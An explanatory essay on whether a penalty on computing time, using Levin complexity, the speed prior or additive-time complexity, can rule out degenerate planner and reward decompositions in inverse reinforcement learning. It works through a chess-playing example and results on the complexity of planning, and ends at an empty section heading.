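# Can a penalty on computing time rule out degenerate explanations of human behaviour?

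## What is a degenerate explanation of behaviour, and why might a time penalty help?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for working out what people want from what they do. A program observes someone driving, shopping or playing a game, and searches for goals that would explain the behaviour. AI safety researchers are interested in it because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, but a machine could perhaps learn it by observation. However, people make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their goals and their errors, and an observer who sees only the behaviour has to decide how much to attribute to each.

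Many ways of dividing behaviour into what a person wants and how they act on it are absurd. A person might want nothing and just go through the motions, or they might want the opposite of everything they seem to want and always fail to get it. Both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule them out, because the absurd accounts are also very simple. One response is to require that an explanation also be quick to compute, in the hope that the absurd ones are slow.

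### Planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem. It starts from a person's *policy*, π, a complete rule for which action the person takes in each situation. The policy covers situations that have never come up, including ones in which somebody is manipulating or coercing the person. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner*, p, represents all of the person's rationality and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* if together they produce the observed policy, so that p(R) = π.

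The observer in this set-up is assumed to know the person's whole policy and how the environment works, which is generous. Such an observer can already predict everything the person will do, so more data cannot help them choose between two compatible pairs.

For some purposes, an AI could copy a person's policy without working out the person's goals. But a copy of a human driver brakes late whenever the human would have, while an AI that knew what the driver was trying to do could do it better. Armstrong and Mindermann say engineers tend to want the reward function instead of the policy when the machine has to outperform people or work in new surroundings, or when someone needs to understand what it is doing. The reward function is also usually much shorter than the policy.

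This only works if the AI can tell the goals from the mistakes. Human mistakes are often systematic. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Most existing methods assume instead that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise, so that better actions are more frequent. Under a method that allows only for random noise, a mistake the person makes every time counts as evidence that they like the result. So the AI has to infer the planner as well as the reward function. But if the planner can be anything, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner returns that policy regardless of its input.

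This freedom is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied machines with corrupted reward signals. For any policy an AI chooses, there is a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. An AI that cannot rule out any reward function therefore cannot rule out a shortfall that large.

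Looking inside the person does not obviously help either. Stuart Armstrong's earlier forum post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a toy agent whose entire algorithm is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The same few lines of code fit three different accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it from an unpleasant obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

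### Ann and her queen

To compare the pairs, suppose that Ann plays chess by habit. She looks at the board, is reminded of other positions, and moves without calculating long variations. Her policy is a program of 1,000,000 bits that takes 1,000,000 operations to choose a move, and no shorter program produces the same moves. She has 35 legal moves in each position. Wrapping any small piece of extra code around a program adds 200 bits.

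Ann also overvalues her queen, and won't give it up even when the exchange would win her the game. Most people who know chess would say that she wants to win and misjudges what the queen is worth. This explanation is the *intended pair*, the compatible pair that people would accept as a fair account of what she wants and where she errs. But someone could just as well say that in some positions Ann likes having a queen more than winning, and that she plays flawlessly for what she likes. In the comments to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong raised the same puzzle about a chess program that holds on to its bishops. It may intend to keep them, or it may be trying to win with bad code that overvalues them.

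The queen-loving Ann could at least be a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs are stranger. They are compatible pairs that anyone who has the policy could build mechanically, without thinking about the person at all.

The simplest degenerate explanation combines a *replay planner* with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The replay planner (Armstrong and Mindermann call it the indifferent planner) ignores whatever reward function it receives and outputs Ann's policy. On this account, Ann wants nothing. An AI that tried to maximise her reward function would find all actions equally good, because winning her games and losing them would both score zero.

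The next pair puts all the information in the reward function instead. The *behaviour-encoding reward* gives 1 to the action Ann actually takes in a situation and 0 to every other. With it goes a *greedy planner*, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward and never looks ahead:

p(R)(s) = the action a for which R(s, a) is largest.

The greedy planner scores the 35 legal moves, giving Ann's move a 1 and the other 34 a 0, and plays Ann's move. Under this explanation, she never makes a mistake. Her attachment to the queen counts as a goal, and so does every other quirk of her play, including the slips she would take back if she could. An AI maximising this reward function on her behalf would play exactly as she does, so inferring her goals would be no improvement on imitating her.

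The same reward function also works with a *perfect planner*, one that returns an optimal policy for every reward function. No single action can earn more than 1, so a planner that looks ahead gains nothing by giving up that reward now for a later one, and it also plays Ann's move. Armstrong's forum post used this fully rational planner, while the later paper uses the greedy one. The two planners give the same moves here, but they may differ enormously in how much computing they need.

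The construction is older than either text. A commenter on a web forum had pointed out that one can turn any program into a utility maximiser: let the program pick its action, assign that action utility 1 and all others 0, then take the action with the highest utility. The commenter thought it a merit that the result is only slightly more complex than the original program. Others in the discussion were unimpressed, and one objected that the action must be chosen before the function can score it, so the function plays no part in the choice and predicts nothing. This objection seems right to me when applied to Ann's behaviour-encoding reward, which contains her whole policy and adds a row of ones and zeros.

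[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a complaint about Ann's behaviour-encoding reward this seems right: the function contains her whole policy and adds a row of ones and zeros."]

The last of the three pairs reverses the greedy one. Its reward function gives −1 to the move Ann plays and 0 to the rest, and its planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The two reversals cancel, so the pair still produces Ann's policy. According to this explanation, she makes the worst available move at every turn of every game. An AI maximising the reversed reward function would play any move except the one she would have played.

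This works for any compatible pair of a planner p and a reward function R. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. We call −p and −R the *sign-flipped pair*. The most worrying degenerate pair is the sign-flip of the intended one, in which Ann wants to lose at chess but plans so badly that she wins. An AI that believed this would know exactly what matters to her and work against it. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan suggested to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that nobody can tell a perfect optimiser from someone doing exactly the worst thing by the opposite reward function. Shah agreed that nobody can without additional assumptions.

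Armstrong argued that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the intended one. He was replying to a commenter under the 2018 repost of his post, who described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it, when they could have stabbed themselves. The reversed reward functions favour the stabbing and the zero function is indifferent, so this behaviour seems enough to discard them. A general measure is therefore appealing, because it would push all the bad pairs down the ranking at once.

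### Why short descriptions are not enough

The obvious candidate is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the description lengths of all three degenerate pairs are within a constant of the minimum among compatible pairs. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, and a short program turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Adding that program to the shortest compatible pair therefore gives a degenerate pair that is only slightly longer. The following figures for Ann are not from the paper. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,800 bits, because adding a 200-bit wrapper would then give a program for her policy shorter than the 1,000,000-bit minimum. The replay pair needs one wrapper, for a total of 1,000,200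 bits. The greedy pair needs two, for 1,000,400 bits, and its reversal needs four, for 1,000,800 bits.

They also prove that any compatible pair and its sign-flip have nearly the same description length, because they differ by two minus signs. For Ann, the lengths differ by at most 400 bits. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign have short programs. Without this assumption, one could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single character 0 and everything else is immensely long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they label this claim a conjecture.

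### Charging for time

Description length does not measure how long a program runs. A ten-line program that takes a century to run counts as simpler than a hundred-line program that finishes immediately. Shah, introducing the repost, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to other ways of penalising complexity, though he thought it suggested that they would fail too.

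Another commenter under Armstrong's repost proposed using the gap. In this commenter's view, the reasonable pair has a planner that is much better than chance at achieving its reward function, and the policy is quick to compute from the pair. The commenter could think of no thoroughly unreasonable rule of similar length that met both conditions. They thought computing the policy from "the fully rational planner, with every bias turned into a goal" would be slow, but gave no calculation.

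The intuition has some merit. Ann's brain chooses a move in the time she has, so a faithful account of her thinking cannot need vastly more computation than she uses. A perfect planner might need far more, because it has to find the best policy for any reward function, including one that rewards only checkmate. If Ann and her opponent each have 35 possible moves at every turn, there are about 1.5 million lines of play just four half-moves deep, while Ann uses a million operations for the whole decision.

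Choosing between pairs on this basis requires a rule for weighing program length in bits against running time in operations. Levin complexity and Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior each provide one.

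## What do the speed prior and Levin complexity charge for time?

Levin complexity came out of the problem of how to search for a program that prints a particular string when there is no better method than trying every program. Running them one after another won't work, because the first might never stop. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed running them all side by side and giving the longer ones less time.

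In phase i of the search, each program of up to i bits runs for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is its length. So in phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. If no program has printed the string by the end of the phase, the next phase restarts these programs and gives each twice as many steps.

A program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase where 2^(i−l) is at least t, which is the same as saying that i is at least l + log t. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) Levin complexity, or *Kt*, is the smallest value of this sum among the programs that print the string x:

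Kt(x) = min over p of [ l(p) + log t(p) ].

Adding one bit to a program's length halves its share of the time, so the search takes twice as long to finish running it. Doubling the program's running time also doubles the search time. Kt therefore counts each change as one bit. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) gives an upper bound of 2^(k+1) steps on the search time for a string whose Kt is k. Kt is thus roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would need.

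If a program of l bits has a 2^−l probability of being the right one, Levin's search gives each program time in proportion to its probability. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* describes a problem solver built on this principle, which gives no program more time than its probability multiplied by the total search time. The solver learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

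### The speed prior

Kt is a single number, set by the program with the smallest sum of length and log running time. A *prior* is a probability distribution over all the possibilities before any evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff's prior, the classic one in this field, gives each output x the probability that a computer fed random bits will print x. A program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l, however long it runs. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever stop.

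Schmidhuber wanted a prior under which all the things that take longer than t to compute have a total probability of about 1/t. His FAST procedure is Levin's search without a target: it runs the same phases and writes down whatever comes out. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gave it half the weight. Within a phase, each program that prints x counts for 2^−l, as it does for Solomonoff. The speed prior adds all of this up:

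S(x) = sum over phases i of 2^−i × [ sum of 2^−l(p) over the programs p that print x in phase i ].

A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps first finishes in phase 20, where it contributes 2^−20 × 2^−10 = 2^−30. It finishes again in every later phase, contributing half as much each time, for a total of 2^−29. If it needed 2,048 steps, it would first finish in phase 21 and the total would be 2^−30, so doubling the running time halves the contribution. Smaller increases don't always change the total, which falls only when the running time passes a power of two. A 10-bit program that needs 1,025 steps therefore contributes exactly as much as one that needs 2,048.

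The speed prior counts a program's length twice, whereas Kt counts it once. Schmidhuber's second procedure, GUESS, makes this easier to see. GUESS tosses a coin until it comes up heads and, if that took i tosses, allows 2^i steps. It then starts the computer. Whenever the computer needs another bit of program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply one and halves the time allowance. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l, because all l tosses have to come out right. Supplying those bits also halves the allowance l times, so for t steps to remain, the original allowance must have been about 2^l × t. An allowance that large has a probability of only about 1/(2^l × t).

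*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that, up to a constant factor, a program of length l and running time t contributes 2^(−2l)/t to Schmidhuber's phase-based speed prior. Weighting programs by Kt would instead give 2^(−l)/t. Suppose two programs print the same string, one 10 bits shorter and the other 1,000 times faster. Their Kt scores are almost equal, but the shorter program contributes about 1,000 times as much to the speed prior.

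The speed prior also sums over all the programs that print a string, while Kt depends only on the best one. In that sum, a thousand programs that are each 10 bits worse than the best one together contribute about as much as the best one does.

Schmidhuber devised the speed prior for cosmology. He imagined a programmer who computes every possible universe by the fastest method, and argued that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with a short and fast program. He also predicted that the seemingly random timing of neutron decay comes from a simple pseudorandom generator that nobody has looked for. A speed prior is thus a belief about how the world works, and it could be false. Ann's brain does pick a move in a limited time, which gives the corresponding belief about her some support. But her brain need not work by running a planner on a reward function, and it is less obvious that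 a true description of what she wants has to be quick to run.

### What a speed prior can predict

Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that penalises length only once, so that a program of length l and running time t contributes 2^−l/t. They proved the first general bounds on how well speed priors predict. Their main theorem covers sequences from any random process whose probabilities can be computed to within a constant factor in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. After n symbols, someone predicting with the variant has lost at most about √(n log n) more than someone who knew the process from the start. If the sequence involves no chance, the number of mistakes grows only like log n.

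Schmidhuber's original prior has the same logarithmic bound when no chance is involved. With chance, the proof gives a weaker bound, because the prior penalizes each bit of a description twice. A record of n coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than n bits, so the proof yields only a bound proportional to n, which guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that the logarithmic bound is false for the original prior in this case, but they left the question open.

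Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but hardly practical. The paper's methods approximate the original in time exponential in the string's length n, and the variant in doubly exponential time. Neither can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, always choosing the symbol with the lower probability under that prior would generate a sequence in polynomial time. Predictions made with the prior would be wrong at every step of that sequence, contradicting the theorem, which allows only about log n mistakes.

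The observer of Ann already knows her whole policy, so does not need help predicting her actions. These theorems would still hold if the prior gave nearly all its weight to a degenerate pair.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a fixed-length speed prior that takes only finitely many steps to compute. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) asked whether more computing time would reveal an even shorter description of a string that has already been compressed. Under Solomonoff's prior, there is a real chance of this, but it shrinks the longer the search goes without progress. Under the speed prior, the chance is about zero, because a short program that takes enormously longer to run has hardly any weight. They caution that their proof involves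 absurdly long running times, and that the effect is milder for realistic ones.

### Bits as odds

Even a small penalty in bits can mean a large drop in probability. If no word in a code is the beginning of another, each word of L bits can be given a weight of 2^−L, and the weights will add up to at most one. Conversely, an outcome of probability P gets a code word of about −log₂ P bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) presents this textbook result as the basis for treating a complexity measure as a prior. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to one, and 30 bits means about a billion to one.

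Under Kt, running time adds about 10 bits to the complexity of a program that takes 1,000 operations, and about 30 bits for one that takes 1,000,000,000. If the programs are equally long, the 20-bit difference favours the faster one by about a million to one, which is the ratio of their running times. A program of the same length that finishes in a single step would be favoured over the slower one by the full 30 bits, or about a billion to one.

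Compatible pairs all predict the same moves, so observing those moves can't change the odds the prior sets between two of them. In most kinds of inference, evidence can overturn such odds. For example, if the odds are a billion to one against someone being able to predict fair coin tosses, 30 correct calls in a row bring them to about even. The choice of time penalty therefore matters much more here than the choice of prior does in ordinary statistics, where two people with different priors can expect to agree eventually.

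However, 30 bits is only about four typed characters of code. In Ann's example, a single wrapper adds 200 bits. A program would have to run 2^200 times as long, more than 10^60, for its time penalty to grow by that much. This comparison is not from any of the papers, but it follows from the formula. Kt penalises slowness severely in terms of odds but very little compared with length, so it will separate two pairs only if their running times differ astronomically or their lengths are nearly equal.

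The logarithm is also the smallest possible penalty if the explanation has to state its running time in advance. A plain binary number does not show where it ends, so marking the end takes extra bits. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, computed exact probabilities for 86 million short programs to compare with the predictions of language models. For some tasks they set the time penalty using a code that marks its own end. The penalty for 1,024 steps is then 17 bits instead of 10, and for a billion steps it would be 38. Kt does not need the extra bits because each program has only one running time, which can be found by running it.

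### Charging for the time itself

*Additive-time complexity*, or KT (with a capital T), penalises time much more heavily than Kt because it leaves out the logarithm. It is program length plus running time, so each step adds as much to the total as one bit of code. Armstrong and Mindermann define both measures for pairs in an appendix, where they argue that neither favours the intended pair over degenerate ones. They credit Kt to Levin and say that KT closely resembles a measure that Eric Allender discussed in 2001.

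Let a_p be a program that computes the planner p, and a_R a program that computes the reward function R. The expression a_p(a_R) stands for running the first with access to the second. The two costs are

Kt(p, R) = min [ l(a_p) + l(a_R) + log t(a_p(a_R)) ]

KT(p, R) = min [ l(a_p) + l(a_R) + t(a_p(a_R)) ]

where the minimum is over all programs for p and R.

The planner's program calls the reward program whenever it needs a particular score, so it doesn't have to start with a list of the rewards for every position in chess, which would be impractically long. The time taken by these calls counts towards the planner's running time. If a planner looks up the scores of Ann's 35 legal moves, and each score takes 2,000 operations to compute, the calls add 70,000 operations. A reward program that the planner never calls adds no time, however slow it is.

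The formulas add the lengths of two separate programs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, though one could instead use the length of a single program that generates both. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this choice makes almost no difference for the degenerate pairs, because one of the two programs is always trivial. It might matter for the intended pair, whose programs are both substantial. If both have to contain the rules of chess, adding their lengths counts the rules twice.

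Under KT, a program that takes a billion operations has a penalty 999,999,000 bits larger than a program of the same length that takes a thousand. In terms of odds, that is a one followed by about 301 million zeros, to one, against the slower program. The following table applies the penalties to Ann's program (a million bits, a million operations per move) and to an imaginary program of the same length that takes a thousand times as long. The figures were calculated for this example and ignore constant factors in the speed prior.

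| Measure | Charge | Ann's program | Same length, a billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kt | l + log t | 1,000,020 | 1,000,030 |
| Speed prior | 2l + log t | 2,000,020 | 2,000,030 |
| KT | l + t | 2,000,000 | 1,001,000,000 |

The first two measures depend almost entirely on length. For Ann's program, length and time contribute equally to KT, but only because the example uses the same number for both. For the slower program, KT depends almost entirely on time. Such a heavy time penalty also favours making a program much longer to save some steps, even if the extra code is just a table of answers.

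### What to put on the clock

"Length plus time" sounds like a complete recipe, but several decisions are still open, and some of them can change which pair wins.

One choice is whether to time a single move or the whole policy. The formulas use the time taken to compute p(R), which is a whole policy, but when Armstrong and Mindermann discuss how slow a pair is, they count the work in one situation. Under Kt the choice doesn't matter much. The total time over a billion positions is a billion times the average, so using the total adds 30 bits to every pair and leaves the differences between pairs unchanged. Under KT, using the total multiplies every difference in time by a billion, so description length no longer affects the comparison.

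A penalty on the time taken per move could use either the average or the worst case. Suppose a program takes a million operations in 999 positions out of 1,000 and a billion in the last. Its average is about two million, which gives a time penalty of 21 bits under Kt, while its worst case gives 30. Using the average favours programs that are slow only in rare situations. With the worst case, a program can waste time in all the easy positions without increasing its penalty, as long as it stays below its own maximum. Neither is obviously right for people, who think for a long time about some decisions and hardly at all about others.

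KT adds one bit per step, but a step is not a natural unit. If one counts in thousands of operations instead, the time penalty under KT falls by a factor of 1,000, and the ranking of pairs may change. Under Kt, the same change subtracts about 10 bits from every pair, so the ranking stays the same. This is an advantage of the logarithm, but the number of bits to add for each doubling of time is still arbitrary. Schmidhuber counts length twice, which amounts to adding half a bit per doubling, and one could equally well add two bits or ten. Changing the computer can have a similar effect. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown. If the slowdown squares the running time, the 30 bits for a billion steps become 60.

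Instead of weighing running time against program length, one could set a deadline. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a measure of this kind, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within r steps. (Armstrong and Mindermann call Kt "time-bounded" complexity, which is easily confused with this.) Running time is not penalised up to the deadline, and slower programs are excluded. A deadline suits Ann quite well, since chess players have clocks. But one still has to choose r and decide how many operations in a program correspond to a minute of her thinking.

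The last decision is which reward functions to time the planner on, and a perfect planner's penalty depends on it. A planner is defined by what it does with every reward function, but t(a_p(a_R)) measures only the time it takes on R, the reward function in the pair. If a planner is quick on R, needing a century for any other reward function adds nothing to its penalty. The penalty could instead use the planner's longest running time over all reward functions. But some reward functions take arbitrarily long to compute, so the penalty would be infinite for any planner that has to consult them, unless we counted each call to a reward function as a single step or excluded the slow ones.

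## Why is perfect planning expensive?

The time a perfect planner needs depends mainly on how the world is described to it. The work is manageable if the description lists every possible situation, but if it gives only the rules, as in chess, the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the rules.

Planning researchers usually model the world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total reward. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1.

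### When every state is on a list

The simplest method is *value iteration*. It starts by giving every state a value of 0, then goes through the list and replaces each value with what the best action would yield:

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × the average of V over the states that a may lead to ].

After k sweeps through the list, each state's value is what perfect play would earn from there with k moves left. If γ is 0.99, each sweep reduces the largest remaining error by at least 1%, so about 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a sweep takes at most ten million multiplications, and a laptop can do all the sweeps in seconds.

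One can also write the problem as a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the values of the states. Each state's value must be at least what any action in that state would yield, and the smallest values that satisfy this are the correct ones.

Both methods take time polynomial in the length of the list. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is among the hardest solvable in polynomial time, so splitting it among many processors probably doesn't speed it up much. But if every action has only one possible outcome, parallel computers can solve it very fast. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that although the problem could be solved efficiently in theory, there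 were not yet practical algorithms for large problems.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial methods were only weakly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. For a listed planning problem, the number of operations now has a polynomial bound that depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities, rewards and discount factor have. Yinyu Ye had already proved this for any fixed discount factor γ, so the new result helps when γ may be arbitrarily close to 1 or there is no discounting.

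Problems given as a list of states could already be solved in polynomial time, and the new algorithm does not shorten the list. A planner still has to read every state. The same limit applies to another new result, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games with chance but no hidden information, which the mathematician Gil Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). These games are closer to Ann's situation because she has an opponent, but the algorithm would need a list of legal chess positions, and John Tromp has estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10^44 of them.

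### When the planner gets only the rules

The rules of chess fit on a few pages because they describe pieces and squares instead of whole positions. Most planning problems have compact descriptions of this kind. If a state consists of n facts that can each be true or false, there are 2^n states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 facts. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states therefore takes time exponential in the length of the description.

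STRIPS, a notation from early robotics, describes each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true or false. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and that every other problem solvable within such a memory limit can be translated quickly into it. The result holds because the facts can record the contents of a computer's memory and the actions can carry out its steps, so a plan exists exactly when the computer reaches a particular result.

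Some STRIPS problems have extremely long solutions, but this alone does not make planning slow if the penalty applies to each move. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 64 disks takes 2^64 − 1 moves, yet a simple rule gives the next one almost immediately. The difficulty can also arise at the first move, however. Suppose that reaching the goal earns one point at any time, and that the planner may instead quit at the start for half a point. An optimal planner quits exactly when no plan exists, so its first move answers Bylander's question. (This argument is not from Bylander's paper.)

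Random outcomes make compactly described planning problems harder. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning with compactly described random outcomes is *EXPTIME-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time. A plan that must succeed with certainty has to handle every random outcome, just as a winning strategy in a game has to handle every one of an opponent's replies.

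Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete too. They constructed positions that simulate a game on logical formulas already known to require exponential time to solve. Their version of chess has no limit on the length of a game. If a rule capped the number of moves at a polynomial in n, the problem would be in PSPACE, because a computer could search one line of play at a time and reuse its memory.

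Hidden information can make planning hard even when every state can be listed. A poker player cannot see the other hands, so the best action may depend on everything the player has observed so far. If each step brings one of two possible observations, there are about 10^15 possible histories after 50 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in such *partially observed* problems is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. They also showed that, even with unlimited computation in advance, one probably cannot store the results in a program that chooses optimal actions with polynomial time and memory at each step.

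Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always tell whether a good enough policy exists when the number of steps is unlimited. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, their result covers all the main criteria for a good policy. It holds because a plan made without observations is a sequence of actions, and the probabilities of the hidden states can work like counters of unlimited size. Such a plan can therefore encode any computation, including one that never stops. So without discounting, no program is a perfect planner for all these problems, and neither Kt nor KT can give such a planner a finite score.

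### Which of these bounds have proofs

The bounds for stochastic planning and n × n chess are unconditional. The *time hierarchy theorem* guarantees that computers can solve some problems in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Its proof constructs a problem on which every fast enough program gives at least one wrong answer, and any EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as that one. The theorem dates back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s, and Computational Complexity's obituary *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (2026) credits Stearns and F. C. Hennie with the tightest version known. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* also concludes that, for some very succinct descriptions, provably no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time. The undecidability result is also unconditional.

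The PSPACE results are weaker because they show that planning is slow only if some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution, which nobody has proved. If P = PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, STRIPS planning would be fast in theory. P would also equal NP, meaning that a computer could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Since P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, anyone who shares that estimate should be at least 96% confident that P ≠ PSPACE.

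Even a proof that P ≠ PSPACE would show only that planning takes more than polynomial time, not that it takes exponential time. The difference matters for Kt, which adds a penalty of n bits for 2^n operations. To get exponential bounds for NP problems, researchers often relied on the *exponential-time hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying a logical formula with n variables, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

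Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis may still be true. The algorithm also does not speed up the solution of many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2^n steps. The bounds for chess and stochastic planning never depended on the hypothesis.

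### Looking only a limited distance ahead

A planner can avoid the list of states by starting from the present one and simulating what might happen. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described such a method, *sparse sampling*, in 2002. For each available action, the planner draws C random outcomes from a simulator. It repeats this from each resulting state until it has looked H steps ahead. Then it works backwards, averaging over the random outcomes and taking the best action at each step.

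With A actions, this takes about (A × C)^H simulations. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. But it grows exponentially with H, the *horizon*. With 35 actions and 10 samples of each, looking ten steps ahead takes about 2.8 × 10^25 simulations, or about 85 bits under Kt. A discount factor close to 1 requires a long horizon, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. A sparse-sampling planner is also only nearly optimal.

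Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any method relying only on a simulator needs exponentially many calls in the worst case. If the only reward is at the end of one path among 2^H, the planner can find it only by trying paths. This bound is unconditional, but it does not apply to a planner that can read the rules and reason about them.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the extreme case because it plans without being given the rules. It uses Solomonoff's prior to weight every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It then searches through all sequences of actions and observations up to its horizon and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can compute Solomonoff's prior.

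Hutter also defined AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that computers could run in principle. It considers all policy programs of up to l bits and gives each of them t steps per decision. It keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward, and follows whichever of these gives the highest estimate. After an initial search for proofs, each decision takes about 2^l × t steps.

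The logarithm of this is l + log t, the same sum as in the definition of Kt. If AIXI*tl* had to search all programs as long and as slow as Ann's, its time alone would add 1,000,020 bits to its Kt score, as much as the whole score of Ann's program. Hutter does not make this comparison, but it shows that searching blindly for a policy adds about as much to a Kt score as writing the policy down.

### What perfect chess would cost Ann

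Suppose Ann's opponent always makes the worst reply for her, and examining a line of play takes one operation. A full search ten half-moves deep visits 35^10 lines, or about 2.8 × 10^15. Under Kt, this search adds about 51 bits, compared with 20 bits for the million operations Ann actually uses. Searching eighty half-moves deep, a typical length for a whole game, would add about 410 bits.

Full search is wasteful, however. The standard improvement, *alpha-beta pruning*, skips moves that cannot affect the answer. Once one reply refutes a move, the search can ignore the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, it has to examine only about twice the square root of the number of lines. Another alternative is value iteration over all legal positions. Eighty sweeps with 35 moves per position give the same answer as a search eighty half-moves deep, and the amount of computation hardly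 grows if the game gets longer.

The following figures are calculations for this example and do not come from any of the papers. Under KT, the time penalty in bits equals the number of operations.

| Method of choosing one move | Operations | Time charge under Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own program | 10^6 | 20 bits |
| Full search, 10 half-moves | 2.8 × 10^15 | 51 bits |
| Best-case pruning, 10 half-moves | 1.1 × 10^8 | 27 bits |
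| Full search, 80 half-moves | 3.4 × 10^123 | 410 bits |
| Best-case pruning, 80 half-moves | 1.2 × 10^62 | 206 bits |
| Value iteration over all positions, 80 sweeps | 1.3 × 10^48 | 160 bits |

Under Kt, perfect planning therefore incurs a surprisingly small penalty. Value iteration would take far longer than the age of the universe on any computer, yet its running time adds less to the penalty than a single 200-bit wrapper. Under KT, even the full search ten half-moves deep incurs a penalty more than a billion times that of Ann's whole program.

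The table shows the computing time for a single move. The result is very different if the penalty covers the whole policy. Value iteration computes the moves for all positions at once, so its 1.3 × 10^48 operations come to only 2,800 per position, whereas Ann's program uses a million. Counted this way, the perfect planner is more than 300 times as fast as Ann's program, provided that the computer can reach any cell of an impossibly large memory in one step. A time penalty meant to be large for perfect planning should therefore apply to each decision separately.

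### Hard classes and easy cases

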